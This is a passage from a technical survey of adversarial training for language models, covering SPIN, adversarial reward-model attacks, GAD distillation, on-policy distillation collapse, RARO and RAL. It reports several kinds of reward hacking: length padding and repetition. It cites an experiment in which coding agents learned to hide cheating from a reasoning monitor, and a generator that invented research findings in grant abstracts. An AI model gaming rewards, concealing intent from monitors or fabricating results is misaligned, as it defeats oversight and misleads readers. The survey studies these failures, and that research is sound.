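This is DPO's loss with the reference answer marked as preferred and the model's earlier answer as rejected. Both texts are fixed during the update, so the gradient does not have to pass through sampled tokens.

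Chen and colleagues proved that the objective reaches its optimum only when the model matches the reference distribution, but their proof doesn't guarantee that every sequence of updates gets there. In the first section's two-text example, a weak KL penalty made the generator overshoot the reference share of A. If each SPIN round trained to its ideal solution with λ = 0.5, the model would go from writing A 20% of the time to 98.5%, and the next round would return it to 20%. Preventing this cycling requires a strong enough KL penalty or limited training in each round.

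SPIN used 50,000 reference answers to further train a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. This raised the model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.94 to 6.78. Further likelihood training on the source collection did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. SPIN's results were comparable to those of a model trained with 62,000 additional preference comparisons. Each round requires new answers from the model but no new human labels.

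### Rewards learned from demonstrations

SPIN stores its reward in the generator's probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a separate reward that would explain expert answers, or demonstrations. Suppose the generator is always ideal for the current reward r under a KL penalty with price β. The gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood with respect to the reward model's weights is then

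(1/β) · (E_demo[∇r(x)] − E_q[∇r(x)])

As in AREL, training raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers the reward of generated answers. This maximizes likelihood only if the generator is fully trained for every new reward. In practice, training alternates between the reward model and the generator, so the instabilities of adversarial training can return.

According to Cai and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) showed that a classifier trained on demonstrations can supply a useful reward for best-of-N selection. They did not train the classifier and generator jointly, so the generator could not exploit the classifier during training. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) used inverse reinforcement learning to add a term to likelihood training, and reported more varied output without a loss in task performance. Their method works on a fixed collection of demonstrations, which avoids the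 computation needed to sample new text.

### Attacking the reward model in advance

A third model can search for the reward model's errors before the generator trains. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which trains an adversary to write answers that one reward model, R₁, scores highly and another, R₂, scores poorly. If R₁ rates an answer above the ordinary generator's average, the adversary's reward is

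R₁(x) − λ · R₂(x)

with λ around 10. Otherwise, the adversary gets a lower reward that still increases with R₁. The large λ matters because two models can disagree about how good an answer is while both rate it highly.

The attacks exposed obvious faults in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79–100% of the attacks on these models. For one of the models, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks, while human judges confirmed 83%, so a language model used as a judge can miss the same errors.

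Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an adversarial one as rejected. They then retrained the reward model and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Generators trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Their best score in the controlled test rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability.

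The full procedure took 672 hours on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more adversarial examples eventually hurt performance, probably because they were too similar. The search also misses any error that R₁ and R₂ share. But the reward model stays fixed while the generator trains, so the generator doesn't have to optimize a changing reward.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested attacks that altered characters and words, swapped tokens chosen with the model's gradient, or inserted sentences. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another, while combining several methods worked better and reduced reward exploitation in RLHF. Tamber and colleagues also found that weak attacks could make a model look more robust than it was, so they allowed up to 512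 rounds of edits per text.

### When both models settle on the same exploit

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) warns that a reward model and a generator that keep adapting to each other can converge on a shared shortcut. The survey presents APO as a remedy because it trains its reward model against the generator's current output. APO's own tests suggest that this training is not enough, since the reward model became unusable without human comparisons.

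Fixed reference text also provides some protection, because a discriminator trained on it gives lower scores to anything the generator overuses relative to that text, such as flattery. If a model labels its own training data and favors flattery, nothing in the data corrects the error, so the warning applies most strongly to systems that judge their own outputs. Reference text cannot correct a fault that is equally common in the reference answers, or one that the reward model cannot detect. APO's reward model and generators all came from the LLaMA family, which makes the reward model more likely to miss the generators' faults.

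Training against an updated evaluator can also lead a generator to hide an exploit. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a monitor read coding agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's judgment became part of the reward, the agents learned to conceal their intentions while continuing to cheat.

Wolf and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for updating the reward model. They measured progress with a gold score that the generator never trained on. Their method needs new preference labels in every round, while APO and SPIN reuse existing data. None of these experiments compared new labels with adversarial updates at equal cost.

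## Learning from a teacher model's text, 2025–2026

Developers often train a small language model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher, which is called distillation. If they have the teacher's weights, they can compare the two models' probabilities for every token. But the companies behind many of the strongest models sell only the text their models generate, without the probabilities. Researchers call this setting black-box distillation.

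The standard method is supervised fine-tuning, here likelihood training on the teacher's answers. The student never trains on its own text, so the exposure bias argument applies. A discriminator can make such training possible by scoring the text the student generates, without further queries to the teacher.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and trained students with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a single score, D. Training has five steps:

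1. In a warm-up pass over the data, the student trains on the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood. The discriminator meanwhile learns to score the teacher's answer to each prompt above the student's.
2. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator's score for each answer is its reward.
3. GRPO, which compares the rewards within each group of answers, updates the student. A very small KL penalty (β = 0.001) applies.
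4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs per prompt, each consisting of the teacher's answer and one of the student's.
5. Steps 2 to 4 continue for two more passes over the data.

The discriminator's loss for a pair is the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models:

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the teacher's answer is ahead by 2. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes neither this loss nor GRPO's update, so the discriminator doesn't need a common scale for easy and hard prompts.

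For the evaluation, GPT-4o answered each test prompt and then scored both its own answer and the student's. A result of 50 means the student's answers scored as well as GPT-4o's. The table gives results for new LMSYS prompts and averages for three other test sets. The teacher scored 51.7 on the LMSYS prompts and averaged 49.8 on the other sets.

| Student | LMSYS, before | LMSYS, fine-tuning | LMSYS, GAD | Others, before | Others, fine-tuning | Others, GAD |
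|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD beat fine-tuning in every test, usually by more on the unfamiliar test sets. In almost all human comparisons with the original or fine-tuned models, raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the other model's less than 30%. The fine-tuned student's answers shared more short word sequences with the teacher's but scored lower, which suggests it had partly learned the teacher's phrasing.

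The largest student scored 52.1, higher than its teacher, but this does not show that its answers were better. The judge's instructions included rewarding detail, and this student's LMSYS answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 after fine-tuning.

GAD depended on keeping the student and the discriminator in balance. Without the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student's LMSYS score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the discriminator telling the student's text from the teacher's too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score was 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Replacing the pairwise loss with the original GAN's real-or-generated loss lowered the same student's score to 47.9, which removed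 most of the gain over fine-tuning.

### Freezing the discriminator

To test whether the discriminator had to keep learning, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one pass, froze it and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. When the student and discriminator trained together, answer length stayed stable over thousands of steps.

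A frozen discriminator can produce this result if it has learned that reference texts tend to be longer. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a simple discriminator whose score can be inspected directly, because it uses only an answer's length and topics. In one of two experiments, length ℓ, measured in units of 2,048 tokens, added

2.57 · ℓ + 2.75 · ℓ²

to the log-odds that an expert had written the answer. Leaving topics aside, going from 300 to 1,300 tokens raises the log-odds by 2.3, which multiplies the odds by ten. The score keeps rising beyond any length the experts used.

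When a language model trained on scores from a frozen discriminator, the distance between the distributions of its answer lengths and the experts' ended up at about 950 to 990 tokens. With a discriminator that kept learning, the distance was 130 to 170 tokens. By the end of training with the frozen discriminator, the model's reward was high, but the discriminator ranked the model's answers above the experts' more than 90% of the time, which is worse than chance at its original task of telling them apart.

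GAD's test is good evidence that updating the discriminator prevents this kind of exploitation, but weaker evidence of how well joint training controls length in general. Ye and colleagues saved the student every 50 steps and reported the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. Even after this selection, GAD's LMSYS answers were on average 13–33% longer than the teacher's.

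### Keeping the student's older answers

GAD's discriminator compares the teacher's answers with only the student's latest ones, which leaves it open to the forgetting and cycling seen in earlier GANs. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a replay buffer. Half of each discriminator batch comes from the latest answers and half from a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, each stored with its prompt and the teacher's answer. The student still trains only on new answers.

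They first proved what such a discriminator learns. Let τ(y) be the teacher's probability of answer y to a given prompt, and n(y) its probability in whatever mixture supplies the student answers. For two answers y and z, let d be the score of y minus the score of z. The pair contributes

τ(y) · n(z) · log(1 + e^(−d)) + τ(z) · n(y) · log(1 + e^d)

to the loss. This is smallest when d = log[τ(y)/n(y)] − log[τ(z)/n(z)]. The ideal score is therefore the log of the density ratio τ/n plus a constant, so changing the pool changes the reward itself.

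Their example uses the same numbers as the first section's two-text example. The teacher writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. An ideal discriminator trained only on current answers scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If the pool contains A and B equally often and supplies half of the batch, the mixture is 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. A temporary shift in the student's answers therefore has less effect on the reward.

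In this example, however, the smaller gap would not change the student's update, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Ma and colleagues note that the pool matters when there are more than two kinds of answer and their scores change by different amounts. Old answers also bias the reward, as in any replay buffer. The pool limits this bias by covering only the last 16 training steps. It can still smooth out rapid changes, but it can't preserve mistakes from much earlier in training.

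Ma and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of discriminator examples and updates. Three language models judged the answers, and the scores below are averages over four test sets. The judges use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Student and judge | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Qwen2.5 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
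| Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Qwen3.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Gemma 3 | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Qwen2.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Qwen3.5 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Gemma 3 | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Using older answers raised GAD's average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points. Scores rose for all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, although these comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and answers. The table also confirms GAD's advantage over fine-tuning, but the advantage ranges from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

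The researchers also tracked how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above a new student answer. Over 748 updates, this accuracy fell below 50% six times with ordinary GAD, with a low of 41%, and once with the pool, at 46%. These figures come from one run, and the two students wrote different answers, so the discriminator may not be the only reason for the smoother curve. Average accuracy was about 90% for both. It would be 50% if the student matched the teacher, so neither student came close to being indistinguishable from GPT-5-Chat.

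### Other weaknesses in GAD's reward

A discriminator can tell a teacher's answers from a student's and still give the student little to learn from. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved that if the average score of the student's answers is fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when they all score the same. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2. Two student answers with scores of 1 and −1 give an average loss of 0.18, while two with scores of 0 give 0.13. But GRPO learns only from differences between the scores of the student's answers.

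The theorem by Ma and colleagues does not contradict this. An ideal discriminator still distinguishes between student answers if the teacher would write some of them more often than others. But when teacher and student text are easy to tell apart, the loss does little to make the discriminator rank the student's answers. Throughout one GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a reward spread less than 15% of the overall spread. GRPO scales up these small differences, including any noise, to match those in other groups.

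The proposed remedy penalizes the discriminator unless the eight scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and then widens the larger gaps before the student's update. For a 3-billion-parameter student, this raised the LMSYS score from 48.4 to 50.2. The same paper reports results from retraining GAD on several small students. With GPT-5 as the teacher, GAD scored higher than fine-tuning on LMSYS for three of them but lower for the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama (42.6 versus 43.0).

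*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found smaller gains from GAD than from the other on-policy methods it compared. The paper suggests that in tasks such as mathematics, where the student may start far from the teacher, the discriminator quickly becomes so good at telling the two apart that it no longer distinguishes between the student's attempts.

GAD's gains may not require a continually updated discriminator. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the untrained student answer each prompt once. After a warm-up on the teacher's answers, they trained the student using DPO, with the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's original answer as rejected. This is close to a single round of SPIN. SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average, and took about 4 hours instead of 40 for a 7-billion-parameter student.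 Chen and colleagues did not retrain GAD, so other differences in setup may have contributed.

Taking SODA's rejected answers from another model instead of the student lowered one student's score from 49.2 to 48.0. Replacing the student's original answers with newer ones during training also lowered it, to 48.5 or 47.8 depending on the timing. SODA can use fixed examples because the student doesn't sample new text and search for whatever scores highest, as it did when trained against GAD's frozen discriminator.

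### Collapse with a fixed teacher

When developers can see the teacher's probabilities, they don't need a discriminator. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and each token earns

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Summed over the answer, this reward is the log of the density ratio, which GAD's discriminator estimates. The method is therefore similar to GAD with a perfect, always up-to-date discriminator, except that every token gets its own reward. Training can still collapse even though the teacher doesn't change.

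Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, trained three student–teacher pairs on mathematics. Training went well at first, but then, within about 30 steps, nearly all answers began running to the length limit, 30–60% became highly repetitive, and accuracy fell sharply. Repeated tokens received about four to nine times the average reward of other tokens. They had received more from the start but were too rare to matter. Once repetition became more common, each update reinforced it.

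A teacher can reward text that it would almost never write. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The teacher's own answers reached the length limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Even before training, the student's highest-reward answers tended to be long and repetitive. The training loss converged normally and did not reveal the problem. With another teacher and student, answers with higher rewards were shorter and more often correct, and accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1% without a collapse.

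The reward formula may explain why the student can repeat itself with little penalty. After a phrase has appeared several times, both models may assign a probability close to 1 to its appearing again. The reward is then close to zero, which is better than the negative rewards the student often gets for ordinary reasoning. The teacher might assign a very low probability to the first repetition, but the resulting penalty does not carry over to later tokens.

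When training averages the rewards over an answer, the student can also raise its reward by changing the answer's length. If 200 tokens of faulty reasoning each receive −0.5, adding 1,800 filler tokens with a reward of zero raises the average to −0.05. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, observed this padding and also found that the student sometimes wrote a safe opening and stopped before the difficult part. In both cases, the average reward rose while accuracy fell. Limiting extreme token rewards reduced the problem.

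*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some runaway answers to teachers and students that mark the end of a text with different tokens. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), the coding model GLM-4.5-Air became severely repetitive while its loss fell. A different way of turning the teacher's scores into updates caused no repetition. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that the number of answers reaching the length limit rose from 3 of 64 to between 38 and 46. Having the teacher write parts of the training text did not prevent this.

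The successful remedies mostly keep bad answers from dominating the updates. Cui, Yan and colleagues ignored answers that reached the limit, which raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a fine-tuned student raised it to 16.4%, although that student was also better to begin with. Luo, Chuang and colleagues added a KL penalty and likelihood training on good solutions. The penalty alone raised accuracy from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the likelihood training raised it to 35.7%. Text GANs relied on human text in much the same way.

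### How much to blame the moving target

These collapses happened without a changing discriminator, which is an obvious possible cause when adversarial training fails. A fixed teacher and a frozen discriminator both gave high rewards to kinds of text that the student could write but the reference source rarely produced, and the student then wrote more of it. A discriminator that keeps learning can correct such errors.

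GAD improved when replay made its reward less sensitive to the latest answers, which suggests that changing the discriminator can still hurt training. The best rate of change therefore seems to lie between freezing the discriminator and training it only on the current student. The discriminator has to adapt faster than the student can exploit its errors, without changing too much in response to each new batch.

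It is unclear how much of GAD's instability comes from its changing reward. GAD's student models wrote chat answers of up to 1,536 tokens and received one score per answer. Most of the collapses with a fixed teacher occurred in mathematics, often with limits of 8,192 tokens or more and a reward for every token. These differences could affect both how often training collapses and why.

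## Learning to reason from reference answers, 2025–2026

Developers usually train reasoning models by using a verifier to reward correct final answers, and let the models discover useful reasoning themselves. Many tasks have no verifier but have plenty of good answers. Cai and colleagues give financial analysis and creative writing as examples. A discriminator trained on those answers could provide the reward instead.

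Likelihood training suits this problem badly, for a reason that has nothing to do with exposure bias. The model's probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it:

q(answer | question) = Σ q(reasoning, answer | question)

This sum cannot be computed, so fine-tuning on answers alone teaches the model to answer without reasoning, and fine-tuning on reasoning requires someone to write the reasoning first. A policy gradient avoids both problems. The generator writes its reasoning and an answer, the discriminator scores only the answer, and the update changes the probability of every token, including those in the reasoning.

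### One model in both roles

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), trains a single language model as both generator and discriminator. The generator answers each question 16 times. The discriminator receives one of these answers and the reference answer, reasons about the pair, and then either picks the one it judges to be the reference or calls a tie. Half of the discriminator's training pairs use new answers, and the other half use answers from a replay buffer of all earlier ones.

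In the mathematics experiments, the discriminator earns 1 for picking the reference answer, 0 for picking the generator's answer and 0.55 for calling a tie. It therefore does best by calling a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the reference. The generator earns 1 when the discriminator picks the generator's answer and 0.6 for a tie.

RARO was tested on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The third task was writing poetry, with about 40,000 published poems as reference texts. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged whether the model's poem or the original was better. One rival method rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable.

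| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry wins, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Probability of the reference answer as reward | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifier | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from training with a verifier, but only 60% on DeepMath with the larger model. The discriminator's task is much harder on DeepMath because checking an answer often means solving the problem, while a few sums are enough to check a Countdown solution. In poetry, a win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5 chose the model's poems as often as the originals. RARO's win rate was 25%, about four times that of fine-tuning, but no human readers judged the poems.

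RARO taught the Countdown model to search. In one published example with a target of 24, the model found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt, after repeating some earlier attempts and labeling results of 36 and 50 "too low". The discriminator compared only final answers, so the reward did not directly correct these errors. The search still helped, and accuracy rose to 61.3% when the model could write 4,096 tokens, twice its limit in training, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%.

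Each RARO training step took 15% longer than training with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the discriminator has to learn the task before its reward is useful.

### What happens without each part

Cai and colleagues retrained the smallest DeepMath model five times, leaving out one component each time.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
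| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Discriminator judges single answers | 36.9% |
| Discriminator doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the benefits of sharing one model and of allowing ties are uncertain. Removing either the discriminator's reasoning or the replay buffer has a clearer effect, lowering accuracy to the level of fine-tuning.

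Without reasoning, the discriminator called every pair a tie, because a tie gave a higher reward than guessing. A discriminator that can't tell which answer is right will pick the reference answer about half the time and receive 0.5 on average, whereas a tie always gives 0.55. When every pair is a tie, the generator receives 0.6 for every answer, so subtracting the average reward leaves no training signal. Training can still succeed when ties are common. In the successful run, the discriminator settled at about 70% ties after 150 steps.

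Without the replay buffer, the discriminator's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. The generator had learned to rotate through a fixed set of tricks, returning to each one once the discriminator could no longer detect it. Here too, the discriminator eventually judged every comparison a tie, and learning stopped. This is clearer evidence of cycling than researchers had found in the early text GANs.

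Some instability remained even with the buffer. In the poetry experiment, which used it, the rewards for both roles and the quality scores still oscillated, although the quality scores trended upward.

### Scoring the reasoning itself

A single score for the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a discriminator to score individual tokens of the reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, adapts the AIRL method from robotics and needs reference solutions that include the reasoning.

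A discriminator trained to distinguish reference solutions from generated ones could succeed by recognizing their style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore labeled generated solutions as positive examples if they reached the same final answer as the reference. As negative examples, they used generated solutions with other answers and reference solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a flipped sign. When they didn't compare final answers, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 31% instead of 56% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

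On questions with one correct answer, comparing final answers serves much the same purpose as using an external verifier, although the R-AIRL paper describes its method as verifier-free. R-AIRL's results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where two good answers can differ.

The discriminator scored either only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The generator's reward was the average log-odds over the solution. The table shows accuracy for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

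| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | MedReason (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 70.1% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| R-AIRL, last token | 85.8% | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| R-AIRL, every fifteenth token | 78.8% | 50.6% | 66.3% |
| R-AIRL, every token | 38.4% | 43.8% | 67.6% |
| Verifier | 89.0% | 53.5% | 69.2% |

Across three base models and three datasets, the last-token version beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, some by very little. The verifier did better than every version of R-AIRL in all nine. Scoring every token was the least stable choice, because each mistake by the discriminator added noise to the reward, and the reward could rise while accuracy did not.

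Fanconi and colleagues also used the scores after training. They had each model write 16 solutions and kept the one with the highest average score, which raised accuracy in 26 of 27 tests. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the model whose accuracy on GSM8K had been only 38.4%.

To test whether the scores could locate mistakes, researchers inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the score. With the best discriminator, the drop was within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. With a stricter limit of one token, the rate was as high as 65.8%, compared with 12% by chance. The inserted errors were the same kinds as those in the discriminator's training data, so a model's natural mistakes may be harder to find.

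### A separate, larger discriminator

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) returned to using reference answers that contain no reasoning. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), uses a separate discriminator that can be much larger than the generator. The discriminator receives a question and one final answer, and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability it gives to A is the generator's reward. RAL resembles TextGAIL, except that the generator never trains on the reference texts.

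RAL thus uses separate models and a discriminator that judges single answers without reasoning, all of which had lowered RARO's accuracy. RAL probably works anyway in part because its reward is less noisy. When RARO's discriminator judged single answers, the reward was a sampled verdict of 0 or 1, and the two become equally likely once the generator matches the reference answers. RAL's reward would then be a constant ½, which GRPO cancels when it subtracts the average. But Bou and colleagues did not test RAL on DeepMath, where RARO's discriminator needed to reason.

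RAL also limits how fast the reward changes. An update gate skips the discriminator's training step whenever a running average of its accuracy is above 90% for multiplication or 75% for other tasks. The discriminator trains anyway after at most 20 or 50 skipped steps. Professor Forcing used a similar limit in 2016.

In their hardest experiment, Bou and colleagues added a replay buffer of the last 500 batches, which supplied a third of the discriminator's examples. They also computed rewards with a slowly averaged copy of the discriminator. After each update, the copy's weights moved 0.5% of the way towards the discriminator's latest weights. At that rate, the copy would take about 140 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed target.

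They first tested RAL on three tasks that do have verifiers, which they used only to measure the results:

- In multiplication, the model multiplies two four-digit numbers.
- In Countdown-Code, it edits a Python file so that an expression built from given numbers equals a target.
- In SMILES-to-formula, it reads a molecule in a text notation called SMILES and gives its chemical formula.

On tasks like multiplication, an ideal discriminator is almost a verifier. Each question has only one reference answer, so p(x) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else. The formula for D* from the first section then gives every wrong answer a score of 0 and the correct answer 1/(1 + q), where q is the generator's probability of being correct. That score is 0.91 if the generator is right 10% of the time and 0.53 if it is right 90% of the time. In the second case, the discriminator could tell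 reference answers from generated ones only 55% of the time, but its scores would still perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment, the discriminator's accuracy likewise fell towards 50%, while its scores continued to track how far each product was from the correct one.

The table shows accuracy, except for Countdown-Code, where it shows the average reward from the verifier. One row multiplies the discriminator's score by the verifier's, as in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

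| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier and discriminator | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, discriminator the size of the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest discriminator | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

RAL's leads over the verifier in the first two columns are within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer, so these results show that RAL can match a verifier but not that it is better.

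Discriminator size made a large difference. In Countdown-Code, where the generator had 1.7 billion parameters, small discriminators stopped helping the generator or made it worse as training went on. A discriminator with 14 billion parameters came close to the verifier, and one with 32 billion passed it after 4,000 steps. Larger discriminators' scores also tracked the size of the generator's errors more closely. In older GANs, a stronger discriminator often gave the generator less to learn from, and in GAD a larger one lowered the student's score. RAL's update gate may have helped prevent this, but Bou and colleagues did not compare runs with and without it.

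The comparison with fine-tuning varies most between tasks. Fine-tuning failed almost completely at multiplication because it taught the model to write an eight-digit product without intermediate steps. On SMILES-to-formula, fine-tuning easily beat every form of reinforcement learning, presumably because the model could learn to produce the formula directly. RAL beat the verifier there too, perhaps because a discriminator can still rank a group of answers that are all wrong or all right, when the verifier's reward is useless. But a developer with reference answers for this task would do best to fine-tune on them.

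In these tests, RAL had some help that would not be available on tasks without a verifier. The discriminator's instructions described the reference products as exact and listed the rules for a valid Countdown solution, so the discriminator did not have to infer either from examples. GPT-5.5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and a program removed the incorrect ones.

### Oysters and microplastics

Bou and colleagues then asked an 8-billion-parameter model to write a plausible research abstract but did not name a subject. All 5,000 reference abstracts were medical or biomedical, so the model could learn the subject only through the reward. They compared RAL with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to pick the real abstract from a pair of one real and one generated. The judge was told that the real abstracts were biomedical.

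With the frozen judge, the reward rose steadily while the variety of the abstracts fell. At the end of training, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, though their wording and data differed. This subject did not count as biomedical, because the experiment's definition excluded environmental toxicology. With RAL, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first but recovered to about its starting level.

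Theory predicts this collapse onto one theme when the reward is fixed and the KL penalty is weak. The wrong subject shows a second problem, an error in the judge's preferences that the generator learned to exploit and the judge could not correct. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because Haiku had also never trained on the reference abstracts and gave a reward of 0 or 1 for each comparison instead of a probability. Ye and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their GAD test, where a trained discriminator failed once they froze it.

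### Grant abstracts with invented findings

The largest experiment used about 20,000 abstracts of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The generator, with 32 billion parameters, wrote each abstract from only the grant's title. The discriminator had 235 billion parameters. Evaluators compared a generated abstract with the real one for the same title and tried to pick out the generated one. The human evaluators had a PhD in a biomedical field or were studying for one. The table shows how often evaluators chose wrongly. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

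| Source of the abstract | Humans fooled | Five language models fooled, average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Generator before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Generator after fine-tuning | not tested | 4% |
| Generator after RAL | 55% | 35% |

The human result has a nine-point margin of error and is consistent with guessing, so people could not reliably tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. RAL's contribution is less certain, because the same generator fooled people 44% of the time before training. If that figure has a similar margin of error, chance could explain the 11-point difference. The language models' results are stronger evidence of a change, although the models still identified about two thirds of RAL's abstracts.

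During training, the discriminator's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones from the replay buffer stayed high. The discriminator was evidently not forgetting, so the swings probably came from the generator finding new ways to fool it.

Bou and colleagues report that the abstracts came to present more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on "purported preliminary findings" and experiments to test them. The generator had no findings, so it invented them, which would be data fabrication in a real application. For a proposal on acute kidney injury, it wrote that the applicants had already developed a drug-carrying nanoparticle that worked better in mice than the leading drug candidate. For one on aging blood stem cells, it wrote that the applicants had discovered that a gene called Zfp335 keeps young stem cells working. The real applicants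 had not yet identified any such gene and asked for money to look for candidates. Both abstracts fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators.

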